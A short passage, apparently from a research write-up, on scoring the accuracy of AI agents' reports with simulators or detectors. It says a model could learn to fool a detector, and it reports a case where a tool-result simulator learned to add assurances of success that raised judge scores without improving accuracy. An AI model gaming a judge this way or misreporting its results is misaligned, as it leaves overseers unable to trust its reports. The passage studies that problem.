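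In a simulator, a program that knows the true state can score the report. For most real work, the score would have to come from a detector, and a model could learn to write reports that get past it. Yang and colleagues mention a related case, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to simulate tool results learned to insert assurances of success, which raised the judge's scores without making the results more accurate. They haven't tested whether feedback on reports would make agents more accurate or slow them down.
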